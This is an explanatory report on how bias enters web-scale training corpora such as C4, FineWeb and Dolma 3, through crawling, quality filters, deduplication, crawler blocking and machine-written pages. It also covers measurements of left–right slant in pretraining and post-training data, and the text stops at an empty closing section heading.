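# Bias in web-scale training corpora and how it reaches the answers of language models

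## What is a web-scale training corpus, and when is it biased?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a collection of text (or of images with captions) that can run to trillions of words, mostly copied from the public web. Web text covers the world unevenly. English far outweighs every other language, some outlets publish much more than others, and some governments work hard to fill the web with their own account of events. Researchers who study bias in training corpora measure this unevenness, then try to find out how much of it reaches chatbots' answers about politics, places and people.

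### Crawls, corpora and tokens

A crawler is a program that saves a copy of a web page, follows its links and does the same on the pages they lead to. The pages it collects make up a crawl. Most open training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that a non-profit organisation of the same name releases in periodic crawls. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, describe it as a series of partial snapshots made by a crawler that starts from a list of addresses volunteers first compiled in 2008. It over-represents wikis, news sites, blogs and other places where users write the content, and it leans heavily towards English, so it is not a fair sample of the web. The web itself is also uneven, because an active minority of users writes most of it, and they come disproportionately from rich, educated, Western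 democracies. Developers then discard much of the crawl and often add books, code or scientific papers, which introduces further skews.

Models process this text as tokens. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines tokens as short chunks of text, often a few characters long, such as a common word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Developers usually report corpus sizes in tokens, but these counts are less precise than they look because each developer's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) works differently. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report about 6 trillion tokens for the corpus behind their models. *SwaFlow* (2026) counts 6.35 trillion in nearly the same text with another tokenizer. *SwaFlow*'s version of the text did not go through a clean-up step that would have removed 1.63% of it, which explains a little of the gap.

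Six corpora recur in the research on bias.

| Corpus | Approximate size | Source of the text | Models trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 156 billion tokens | One Common Crawl release | T5 |
| The Pile | 300 billion tokens | Web text, academic papers, books, code, legal and medical documents | GPT-Neo, Pythia |
| RefinedWeb | 600 billion tokens (public extract) | Common Crawl | Falcon |
| CulturaX | 6.3 trillion tokens | Common Crawl, in 167 languages | Minerva (Italian and English) |
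| FineWeb | 15 trillion tokens | Common Crawl, in English | SmolLM (on a filtered subset) |
| Dolma 3 | 6 trillion tokens, from a pool of 9 trillion | About three quarters Common Crawl | Olmo 3 |

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is the oldest of these corpora, and its text comes from a single Common Crawl release of April 2019 (Soldaini, 2023, *Ai2 Dolma*). The Pile came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. According to EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1*, GPT-Neo, which was trained on the Pile, was the first large language model whose creators had publicly released its training data. The public extract of RefinedWeb is a fraction of the full corpus of some 5 trillion tokens, so a sample from it covers only part of what the Falcon models were trained on.

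Dolma 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the most useful of the six for this subject because the institute has published the data for every stage of training along with the models. According to the weights in *SwaFlow*, Common Crawl supplies 76% of Dolma 3, scientific PDFs nearly 14% and code about 7%. Wikipedia, counted as a separate source, supplies 0.04%.

### Three places where a slant can get in

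Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model receives a stretch of the corpus and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that did come next a little more probable. Over trillions of repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts, and which opinions usually follow which openings. If "the new tax is" continues with "unfair" three times as often as with "fair" in the corpus, a model that predicts well will give "unfair" roughly three times the probability. This stage produces a base model. For Olmo 3, it used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens of selected material heavy in mathematics, code and question answering, and then a short run on long documents.

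A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They show it example dialogues, then pairs of answers with one marked as better, and often add exercises with checkable solutions. Post-training uses far less data than pre-training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, list 4.05 terabytes for the pre-training corpus Dolma 3, 3 gigabytes for Olmo 3's example dialogues and 810 megabytes for its preference pairs. Even a small dataset can introduce bias, since a handful of people may have made the judgements in it. Ziems and colleagues mention one widely used preference dataset, from Peking University, that relied on 28 annotators.

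Retrieval happens when someone asks a question. The chatbot turns the question into a search query, fetches some web pages and gives the model their text along with the question. The model writes its answer from both, without any change to its weights. A page published this morning can therefore affect an answer this afternoon, although no training corpus contains it, and it can stop affecting the answer tomorrow if the search engine ranks it lower.

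Readers cannot tell from an answer alone which of these caused a slant in it. Switching off web search rules out retrieval. Separating the effects of pretraining from those of post-training is harder because it requires the base model, which developers often don't release. Alibaba, for example, has released the finished weights of Qwen 3 32B but not its base model.

### Biased compared with what?

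A corpus is biased only relative to some standard for what an unbiased one would contain, and researchers use at least three such standards. They may compare the corpus with checkable facts, such as a census count of how many nurses are men. They may compare it with a population's opinions, as recorded in a survey. Or they may ask for parity, meaning equal amounts of text from each political side. Ceron and colleagues measure parity by dividing the number of left-leaning documents in a corpus by the number of right-leaning ones, so a result of 1 would mean balance.

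An invented case shows how these come apart. Suppose a country is arguing over a ban on wood stoves, and a corpus holds 1,000 documents that take a side, 500 for the ban and 500 against. For single policy issues Ceron and colleagues use a balance score,

(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents in support and O the number opposed. It runs from −1 to +1, and here it comes to 0. By parity the corpus is perfectly fair. But suppose also that a survey finds 70% of adults in favour of the ban and 30% against. The same formula applied to the public gives 0.4, so by the survey standard the corpus badly under-represents supporters. A developer could reweight the documents to 700 and 300, which would match the survey and break parity. Unless the public happens to be evenly split, no mixture passes both tests.

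Now suppose that 400 of the documents each describe a particular household with a stove, and that 300 of those households are in the countryside. That is 75%, whereas in the census only 45% of households with stoves are in the countryside. This error is unrelated to the argument over the ban, and rebalancing the two sides of that argument would not necessarily remove it.

The stove corpus contains two kinds of unevenness. A skew is any inequality in the shares of topics, groups, sources or opinions, relative to a stated point of comparison. A distortion is a skew that departs from a checkable fact, like the misplaced stove owners. Supporters and opponents of the ban could both accept that the distortion is a mistake. But more counting will not settle whether a split of 500 documents against 500 is fair, because that depends on what the corpus ought to be like. A slant is a consistent lean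 towards one political side or government, in a corpus or in a model's answers. Ceron and colleagues use "stance" instead of "bias" for a model's political opinions, because readers often take a bias to be something that needs correcting.

Each of these standards has problems. A census describes one country in one year, while a corpus mixes countries and decades. Some people would also object to a corpus that matched the census exactly, because if nine in ten nurses are women, accurate text still associates nursing strongly with women. Using surveys requires deciding whose opinions to count, since one English-language corpus serves users in India, Nigeria and the United States, where public opinion differs on many issues.

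Parity requires someone to decide what the sides are. Ceron and colleagues concede that a single left–right axis is a simplification. Their classifier also puts centrist documents in the same "neutral" class as non-political text, so the ratio leaves out the political centre. Parity is also a poor ideal when one side has the facts wrong. For example, few people would ask for equal numbers of documents for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism.

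Every standard also requires deciding what to count. If the 500 documents against the stove ban are long reports and the 500 in favour are short posts, the corpus is balanced by document, but the model learns from tokens, and most of those come from the reports against the ban.

Polarisation is different from skew. It means that text clusters around opposed positions with little in between. Suppose each document has a score from −2 (fiercely against) to +2 (fiercely for). In one corpus half the documents score −2 and half +2; in another every document scores 0. Both average 0, so neither is skewed by the parity standard, but the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 4 in the first corpus and 0 in the second. The first is as polarised as a corpus can be on that scale. A corpus in which every document scores +1 is skewed but not polarised. The balance score above doesn't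 measure polarisation, because it depends only on how many documents are on each side, not on how extreme they are. Adding text from the weaker side can correct a skew, but if that text is just as extreme, the middle stays empty.

### Why the evidence comes from open corpora

Researchers need the corpus to measure any of this directly, and nobody outside the companies that make the best-known chatbots has it. EleutherAI compares models from 2020 to 2022 with those from 2023 onwards and finds a clear decline in openness about training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were never especially open, but they used to publish substantial detail about their data mixtures and the experiments behind them. EleutherAI attributes much of the decline to lawsuits over training data, and reports that researchers at some companies gave these lawsuits as the reason they could not release their work.

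*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, but the two scores are hard to compare because 55 of the indicators were new and only nine carried over unchanged. Five indicators cover properties of the training data, including its size and its mix of languages and subject areas, which are roughly what someone studying bias would need to know first. Companies earned 15% of the available points on these five on average. IBM earned all of them, while eight of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, earned none. Wan and colleagues also see copyright suits as a reason for companies not to disclose this information, but IBM's score suggests that withholding it is partly a choice.

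The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries using the method set out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Apertus, an open Swiss model, got an A and an A+.

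The low grades reflect how little the forms disclose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* gives the amount of text only as "More than 10 trillion tokens", the same one of three options that would cover both a corpus the size of FineWeb and one ten times larger. When the lab reviewed the first 39 summaries, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), it found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the official template asks for them. Most did not say which release of Common Crawl they had used. Readers therefore cannot work out from the summaries what share of the text comes from state media or left-leaning news.

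Direct measurements of training text come from open corpora like Dolma 3, the Pile and RefinedWeb, and applying the results to the leading chatbots requires an argument by analogy. The analogy has some basis, since Soldaini explains that the Allen Institute built the first version of Dolma to follow other developers' practices as closely as it could, partly so that researchers could study closed models indirectly. But closed developers also use material with no open counterpart. In a passage reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic described the data for Claude 4 as a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic had generated itself. Of these, an open web corpus can stand in for the public internet text.

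## Which web pages end up in a corpus, and which are left out?

Most crawled pages are never used to train a model. To build Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases, and only 3.15 billion, about one in 80, ended up in the training mix. Much of the rest was spam, repetition or text in other languages. The steps that remove these pages also remove some kinds of writing more than others, and developers mostly judge those steps by whether the resulting model scores better on tests.

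| Stage in building Dolma 3 | Web documents remaining |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl releases up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After blocklists, rules and the English filter | 38.7 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Final training mix | 3.15 billion |

### Who writes, and which sites let the crawler in

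Even sites that anyone can edit have an unrepresentative set of writers. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews the research on Wikipedia, which nearly every developer uses as training data. Its editors are disproportionately men and seldom come from rural areas, which the encyclopedia covers less thoroughly. The ten people whom English Wikipedia mentions most are seven US presidents, two figures from Christianity, and Queen Victoria, the only woman.

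Another influential corpus is the one OpenAI built for GPT-2, an early model, from pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men, 59% were aged 18 to 29, 43% were liberal and 19% were conservative. In OpenWebText, a public imitation of that corpus, 1% of the web domains supply 75% of the documents, led by the BBC and the *Guardian*. OpenWebText is tiny by current standards, but it still matters because developers have used it, or OpenAI's original, as examples of good writing when training their filters.

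Site owners can also keep crawlers out, usually with robots.txt, a small file that lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each may visit. Common Crawl's crawler is called CCBot and OpenAI's is called GPTBot. Crawlers can ignore this file, so some owners also set their servers to refuse requests from crawlers they don't want. A paywall has a similar effect, since a crawler without a subscription gets only what the publisher shows to everyone. These barriers shift the crawl towards sites whose owners want them to be read for free, such as shops, company pages, hobby blogs and campaign groups.

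### From a web page to plain text

Common Crawl saves the HTML that a site's server sends, before any scripts on the page run. It therefore misses text that scripts load later, including many comment sections. If a site refuses the crawler's request, the crawler may save the refusal message instead of the page. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) searched ten corpora for repeated documents. The most common one in OSCAR, a corpus made from Common Crawl, appears 1.8 million times and tells visitors that they must register before they can log in. Many of OSCAR's duplicates suggest that sites were automatically blocking the crawler.

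The developer then has to extract the text from the HTML. Common Crawl offers a ready-made text version, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that it kept too many menus and other boilerplate. They trained small models that differed only in their data, and the models did clearly better on text from trafilatura, a program that tries to pick out the main content of a page. *DataComp-LM* (2024) also found that models trained on text from trafilatura or Resiliparse, a faster program, scored at least 2.5 points higher on a combined benchmark than models trained on the ready-made text. A program that looks for main content probably works better on a news article than on a forum page of forty short replies.

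The next step is language identification. FineWeb's classifier gives each document a probability of being in English, and Penedo and colleagues kept those at 0.65 or above. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), about 40% of extracted documents pass this threshold. Most of the exclusions are intended, but the threshold can also remove pages that mix English with another language or use a dialect that was rare in the classifier's training data, even though English speakers would read them without trouble.

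### Rules about lines, symbols and words

Rule-based filters use surface features of the text to remove documents that are very short or very long, contain too many symbols, or repeat themselves. C4's builders also deleted every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark and every page that contained a curly bracket, which usually indicates computer code.

Penedo and colleagues tested C4's rules one at a time. The punctuation rule improved the model most, but it removed around 30% of all tokens. They replaced it with a gentler version, which drops a document only if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation and removes about 10% of tokens. They chose such thresholds by comparing a better batch of web text with a worse one, looking for measurements on which the two differed, and training small models on the filtered results. This produced sixteen candidate rules, and they kept the three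 that raised the average benchmark score most.

The benchmarks consisted largely of school science questions, general knowledge and common-sense sentence completion. A rule that improves those scores may well be good, but the scores would not reflect the loss of poems, song lyrics, chat logs or recipes. Essays and news reports pass the rule easily, but these other texts are full of short lines without full stops.

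Word lists are a blunter filter. C4's builders removed any page that contained even one word from a list of banned terms, most of them sexual or obscene. Some later developers are more careful. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first model for phones, sets a threshold for the proportion of profane words, so that one swear word does not remove a whole page.

### How a quality filter works

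A quality filter is a rule or classifier used to decide which crawled pages are good enough to keep. Classifiers have attracted most of the criticism. To train one, the developer collects reference texts that seem good, such as Wikipedia articles, and a random sample of ordinary web pages. The classifier learns to tell the two groups apart only by which words and phrases are more common in each. It then scores every page in the crawl by how likely that page is to belong to the reference group, and the developer keeps the pages with the highest scores. The classifier receives no information about whether a text is true, useful or well argued.

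Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter OpenAI described for GPT-3, its large 2020 model. They trained it to distinguish reference text from 240 million words of Common Crawl. The reference text contained 80 million words each from Wikipedia, OpenWebText and a collection of books. The filter classified about 92% of unseen text correctly. They applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suit this test because they are all roughly the same kind of writing and each school's address can be matched with census data.

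Articles from larger schools, and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas, scored higher. Each effect was modest, but they add up. The average score was one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. Gururangan and colleagues estimate that a school in a wholly urban county, in an area where 70% of adults have degrees, would score about 12 points above a similar school in a wholly rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. But all these factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and the schools were not a random sample, because they all used the same website template.

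Subject and style mattered much more. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5. A student's long, third-person article about national politics sounds more like the newspapers in OpenWebText than an article about the new canteen does.

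The scores bore little relation to other ideas of quality. Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two sets of scores. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored below amateur fan fiction. The news result is the most worrying for bias, because it means a filter of this kind offers no protection against fluent falsehoods.

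Since GPT-3, many developers have changed the criteria their classifiers use to select pages. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used a language model, Llama 3, to grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with instructions to focus on primary and middle school level. They then trained a smaller model to predict these grades and used it to score all 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb. Keeping pages with a score of at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a cut-off of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion, about 4 trillion more.

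Filtering this way can improve test scores, which gives developers a reason to do it. Small models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a broad exam, and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for those trained on the unfiltered FineWeb. The filtering also changed the mix of topics, raising the share of education, history, culture and politics and lowering that of business, entertainment, travel and property. Models trained on FineWeb were better at predicting text from Reddit, 4chan and a collection of African American tweets, while those trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers.

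Newer methods may select text without a general idea of quality. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes a small model for phones, keeps the quality filters already applied to its sources but adds no classifier of its own. Instead, it scores each sample by its estimated effect on the skills that the developers want. This makes the standard explicit, but it gives no reason to include text that has no measurable effect on those skills.

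### What the filters really select

One might conclude from all this that a quality filter makes the crawl look more like its reference texts, so that a fairer set of reference texts would give a fairer corpus. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only partly right. A perfect classifier trained on equal amounts of reference text and ordinary web text would give a document x the score

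s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref(x) is the probability of finding such a document among the reference texts and p_web(x) the probability of finding it in the ordinary crawl. What counts is the ratio of the two. Suppose that one style of writing has a relative frequency of 4 in the reference texts and also 4 on the web. Its score is 4/8, or 0.5. Another style has a frequency of only 1 in the reference texts, but 0.1 on the web. Its score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The second style wins easily, although it is four times rarer in the texts that the filter is supposed to imitate.

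The filter scores text higher for being unlike the ordinary web as well as for being like the reference. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this by training models on increasingly selective subsets of a large web corpus, using several reference sets. Models trained on more strictly filtered text generally did better on ARC's easier questions. But for most reference sets, they got better at predicting the reference texts only up to a point and then got worse, sometimes worse than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. When the researchers divided one reference set into ten parts by score, prediction kept improving on the highest-scoring part but deteriorated sharply on the lowest, so the filter in effect favored only part of its own reference set.

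They also ran the filter twice. The first pass produced enough good text to train on directly, and a model trained on it got 50.1% of the questions right. They then used that text as the reference for a second pass, and a model trained on the top 1% of the result got 53.8%. This improvement suggests that filtering does more than make up for a shortage of reference text.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* recommends using quality filters mainly to discard bad text in bulk, not to select a small "golden" subset. This would probably also preserve more unusual writing. The paper also complicates an obvious remedy for the bias that Gururangan and colleagues found, which is to add rural newspapers to the reference texts. If similar writing is already common in the crawl, its ratio stays low and the filter may still discard it.

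### Who gets removed

The best evidence on dialect concerns African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many African Americans speak. In "he be driving", "be" marks a habit. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched for AAL in 12 open corpora, using a classifier that other researchers had developed on Twitter posts. They found it in 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, 0.12% in RefinedWeb and 0.007% in the first RedPajama. The share was 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, so the educational filter seems to have cut it by a factor of about 30.

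Deas and colleagues compare those shares with the share of AAL speakers in the US population, which is far higher. Some gap is to be expected, because the corpora contain English from all over the world and people who speak AAL often write in standard English. However, the classifier overcounts AAL. Three native speakers read 1,054 of the C4 texts it had picked out, and even in the most favourable group they found features of AAL in under half. In the group with the highest classifier confidence, they found them in 23%, because many of those pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

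Even among the C4 texts that had AAL features, the readers thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these did not look human-written, and others were marketing posts in which companies imitated the dialect. About 12% of the documents that the classifier had picked out of C4 overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. The readers also rated a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but this figure is unreliable because they agreed with each other no more often than they would have by chance.

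C4's banned-word list accounts for part of the shortage. Deas and colleagues counted AAL documents in C4 with and without the list, and their totals imply that it removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those the classifier had marked as AAL. They also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, comparing AAL pages with pages in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen gave the AAL pages lower scores on average. The AAL pages were also about a third shorter, which may explain some of the gap, because length strongly affects filters of this type. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia in their reference texts, so using formal reference texts does not always make a filter penalise dialect.

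Most of the filters scored transcripts of everyday conversation in African American Language higher than tweets or lyrics, but hardly anyone publishes such transcripts. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters. This seems right, because filters can only select from text that is already on the web.

Filters meant to remove harmful text have different side effects. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested seven filters on samples from Common Crawl. They searched the samples for people listed in Wikidata, an open database, and grouped them by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. Then they counted how many mentions each filter deleted.

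| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's banned words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter, OpenWebText as reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

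The harm filters removed more mentions of women than of men, which Stranisci and Hardmeier describe as a systematic effect. The difference is clear for C4's list of banned words, but for most of the other filters it is a fraction of a percentage point. Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, removed 0.11% of mentions for three of the groups and 0.13% for Western women, a difference of a few dozen mentions. Some of the imbalance arises because pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. A developer may be content to lose those pages, but losing them still makes women appear less often in the corpus.

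Quality filters had much larger effects in the opposite direction, removing mentions of men more often. They also did not help remove harmful text. The filter that used Wikipedia as its reference kept about 90% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged, compared with 85% of all sentences. The harm filters often flagged different sentences. Of those flagged by Dolma's toxicity classifier, only 36% were also flagged by the one used for the Pile. These results cover only people well known enough to be in Wikidata and may not hold for private individuals.

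### Copies and weights

Each copy of a page in a corpus can influence the model, so the treatment of duplicates implicitly gives some pages more weight than others. Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60% of the documents in the Pile were duplicates, mainly because its builders had deliberately repeated some sources. About half of the documents in RedPajama and in LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions, were also duplicates. The most frequent duplicates tend to be dull. The most common one in RedPajama is a template for entries about plant names, with nearly 214,000 copies.

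Removing duplicates can discard good pages and keep worse ones, as Penedo and colleagues found when building FineWeb. They first removed near-copies across all 96 Common Crawl releases at once, starting with the newest. This cut 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, and models trained on the result hardly improved. In a release from late 2013, the tenth of the text that survived was worse than the nine tenths that had been removed. Good pages stay online and are crawled repeatedly, so their older copies had been deleted as duplicates of newer ones, leaving behind advertisements and lists of keywords. Penedo and colleagues therefore removed near-copies only within each release, which left 20 trillion tokens. Further filtering rules reduced the total to FineWeb's 15 trillion.

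FineWeb's builders removed duplicates within each Common Crawl release but not across releases, so an unchanged page can appear up to 96 times, once for every release that includes it. This gives long-lived sites, such as government portals and newspaper archives, more weight than a post that its author deleted after a month. Dolma 3's builders removed copies across the whole collection and kept the most recent version. If 200 local papers reprint the same agency report on otherwise similar pages, Dolma 3's procedure should reduce them to one document, while FineWeb's should leave one for each release.

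How much of a corpus comes from a few sources also depends on how it was built. According to Elazar and colleagues, no single web domain supplies as much as 0.05% of C4. In RedPajama, which adds academic papers as a separate source, a single preprint repository supplies more than 12%. The online shopping platform Shopify hosts more than 6% of LAION-2B-en, so a model that learns from those captions is trained on many descriptions of merchandise.

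Finally, developers decide how much of each source to use. General web pages made up 87% of the pool from which Ettinger and colleagues drew Dolma 3, but 76% of the final mix. The team used only around half of the web text, repeated the code about three times, and repeated a set of web pages on mathematics between four and five times. A token of that mathematical text therefore counts about eight times as much as a token of ordinary web text. They also cut Wikipedia by a third. These weights reflect what the team wanted the model to do, since they chose tests that favour science, medicine, mathematics and code. Within the web text, they also planned to repeat the pages that scored highest for quality, so the quality classifier affects the corpus a second time.

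### Publishers that shut crawlers out

The supply of pages is also changing, because many of the sites that filters rate most highly now block some crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) used archived copies to track the robots.txt files and terms of service of about 14,000 web domains behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. In mid-2023, around 1% of the tokens in these corpora came from sites that completely barred at least one crawler run by an AI developer or a web archive. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and among news sites in that group, from 3% to nearly 45%.

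These figures count a site as restricted if it blocks any of the crawlers, so they overstate the loss to any particular developer. Among C4's largest domains, those with 25.9% of the tokens blocked OpenAI's crawlers, but those with only 13.3% blocked Common Crawl's. Terms of service placed some restriction on 45% of C4's tokens, though most crawlers ignore those terms. Longpre and colleagues expected corpora whose builders respect robots.txt to shift away from news, forums and social media, and towards the websites of organisations and shops.

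A more recent count suggests that the remaining news will also be less reliable. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that grades news outlets. By May 2025, among sites with a robots.txt file, 60% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation ones. The share of reputable sites barring CCBot, the crawler that matters most to open corpora, had risen from 4.8% in September 2023 to 48.3%, compared with 3.1% of misinformation sites.

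Suppose a crawl covers 100 reputable sites and 20 misinformation sites, each with the same amount of text. The misinformation sites then supply 17% of the total. If sites bar CCBot at the rates just given, and the crawler obeys, about 52 reputable sites and 19 misinformation sites remain. The misinformation sites' share rises to 27%, even though they have published nothing new.

The actual effect is probably smaller for now. Blocking a crawler today doesn't remove pages that it collected years ago, and both FineWeb and Dolma 3 draw on many years of releases. Coverage of recent events should suffer most, since older crawls can't contain it. Large developers can also pay publishers for access, which builders of open corpora mostly can't afford. Sites can also block crawlers by means other than robots.txt. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot,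 about a quarter of sites appeared to block them, with hardly any difference between reputable and unreliable sites. They did not examine any training corpus or measure what models have learned, so the shift towards misinformation is only a prediction from access rules.

### Pages that AI has written

Machine-made text was on the web long before chatbots. In the 2019 pages of C4, Elazar and colleagues found clusters of pages that a program had produced from a template, including telephone directory pages that each listed a different number. Such text is easy to recognise, but the output of a modern language model is harder to spot because it comes in complete, well-punctuated sentences that pass every rule described above.

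The age of a corpus therefore affects how much chatbot-written text it can contain. C4 and the Pile predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and RefinedWeb's crawls stop in February 2023. Dolma 3 runs to the end of 2024, so it includes two years of pages that anyone could have written with a chatbot. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues warn of a loop in which misinformation sites, some of which may already publish AI-written articles, allow crawlers, and new models learn from those pages and produce more of the same. Their counts of robots.txt files cannot test this hypothesis.

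Whether such a loop makes a bias worse depends on how much each model exaggerates the bias in its training data and how much of that data is still written by humans. For example, if 60% of human-written documents on an issue take one side, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A model that slightly overstates the majority, by raising the odds to the power of 1.25, produces text that is 62% on the majority side. If each later model overstates the majority in the same way and is trained only on the previous model's text, the share reaches 78% with the fifth model and 98% with the tenth.

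If half of the corpus is human text in every round, with its 60% share unchanged, the share in the whole corpus still rises, but levels off at about 63%. The fresh human text pulls each new corpus back towards 60%, which prevents the exaggeration from compounding. If the models did not exaggerate, the share would change only through random drift in either case.

This calculation simplifies how real corpora behave. People who read chatbots' answers may change their own opinions, in which case the human half would not stay at 60%, and filters could favour or penalise machine-written pages in ways that no simple formula captures. But the calculation does connect the two pressures on the supply of text, because every reputable publisher that blocks crawlers removes some of the human writing that limits the feedback loop.

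## How much political slant do the corpora contain?

About one document in twenty in the large English corpora takes a recognisable political side, and more of those documents lean left than right. In the most thorough count, Ceron and colleagues found between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the pretraining text of three model families. The finding that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones is fairly reliable, but the exact ratios are less certain because two language models did the counting, and even rare mistakes could change the ratios a lot.

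### Sorting documents into left, right and neutral

The corpora are too big to classify in full, so Ceron and colleagues used reservoir sampling, which gives every document the same chance of selection and doesn't require knowing the corpus's length in advance. A program reads the corpus once and keeps a pool of fixed size, which was 500,000 documents for Dolma 3 and 200,000 for most of the others. With a pool of 500,000, the first 500,000 documents fill it, and after that document number k replaces a random member with probability 500,000/k. The team skipped code and mathematics and dropped text that wasn't in English, which left 473,837 documents from Dolma 3.

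The researchers chose Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia because their corpora have no component datasets in common, so a single shared dataset could not produce the same skew in all three. The same page can still be in both Falcon 2's RefinedWeb and Olmo 3's Dolma 3, since both start from Common Crawl.

Two mid-sized language models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document left, neutral or right. They were instructed to consider its partisan vocabulary, the positions it supports and what it emphasises or omits. If one label was neutral and the other was left or right, the left or right label counted. If the labels were on opposite sides, Gemma's counted.

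| Text | Use | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Later pretraining of Olmo 3, on selected text | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example dialogues | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
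| Preference pairs | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The ratio varies between English web corpora. For the corpus behind Olmo 2, the previous generation, the same paper lists 12,790 left-leaning and 4,644 right-leaning documents, or 2.75 to 1.

The dialogue data has by far the most lopsided ratio, but it contains little political text, and the ratio depends on only 523 right-leaning documents. Some of the text labelled left may not be political in the ordinary sense. The most common topics in the post-training data include clusters of words like "stereotypes", "harmful", "respectful" and "inclusive", which sound like an assistant refusing an offensive request. The classifier's instructions list social justice as a left-wing position, so it could easily label such replies left.

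In Dolma 3, left-leaning and right-leaning documents share sixteen of their twenty most common topics. The remaining topics include gender roles and racism for left-leaning documents, and Christianity and the free market for right-leaning ones.

### How far to trust the ratios

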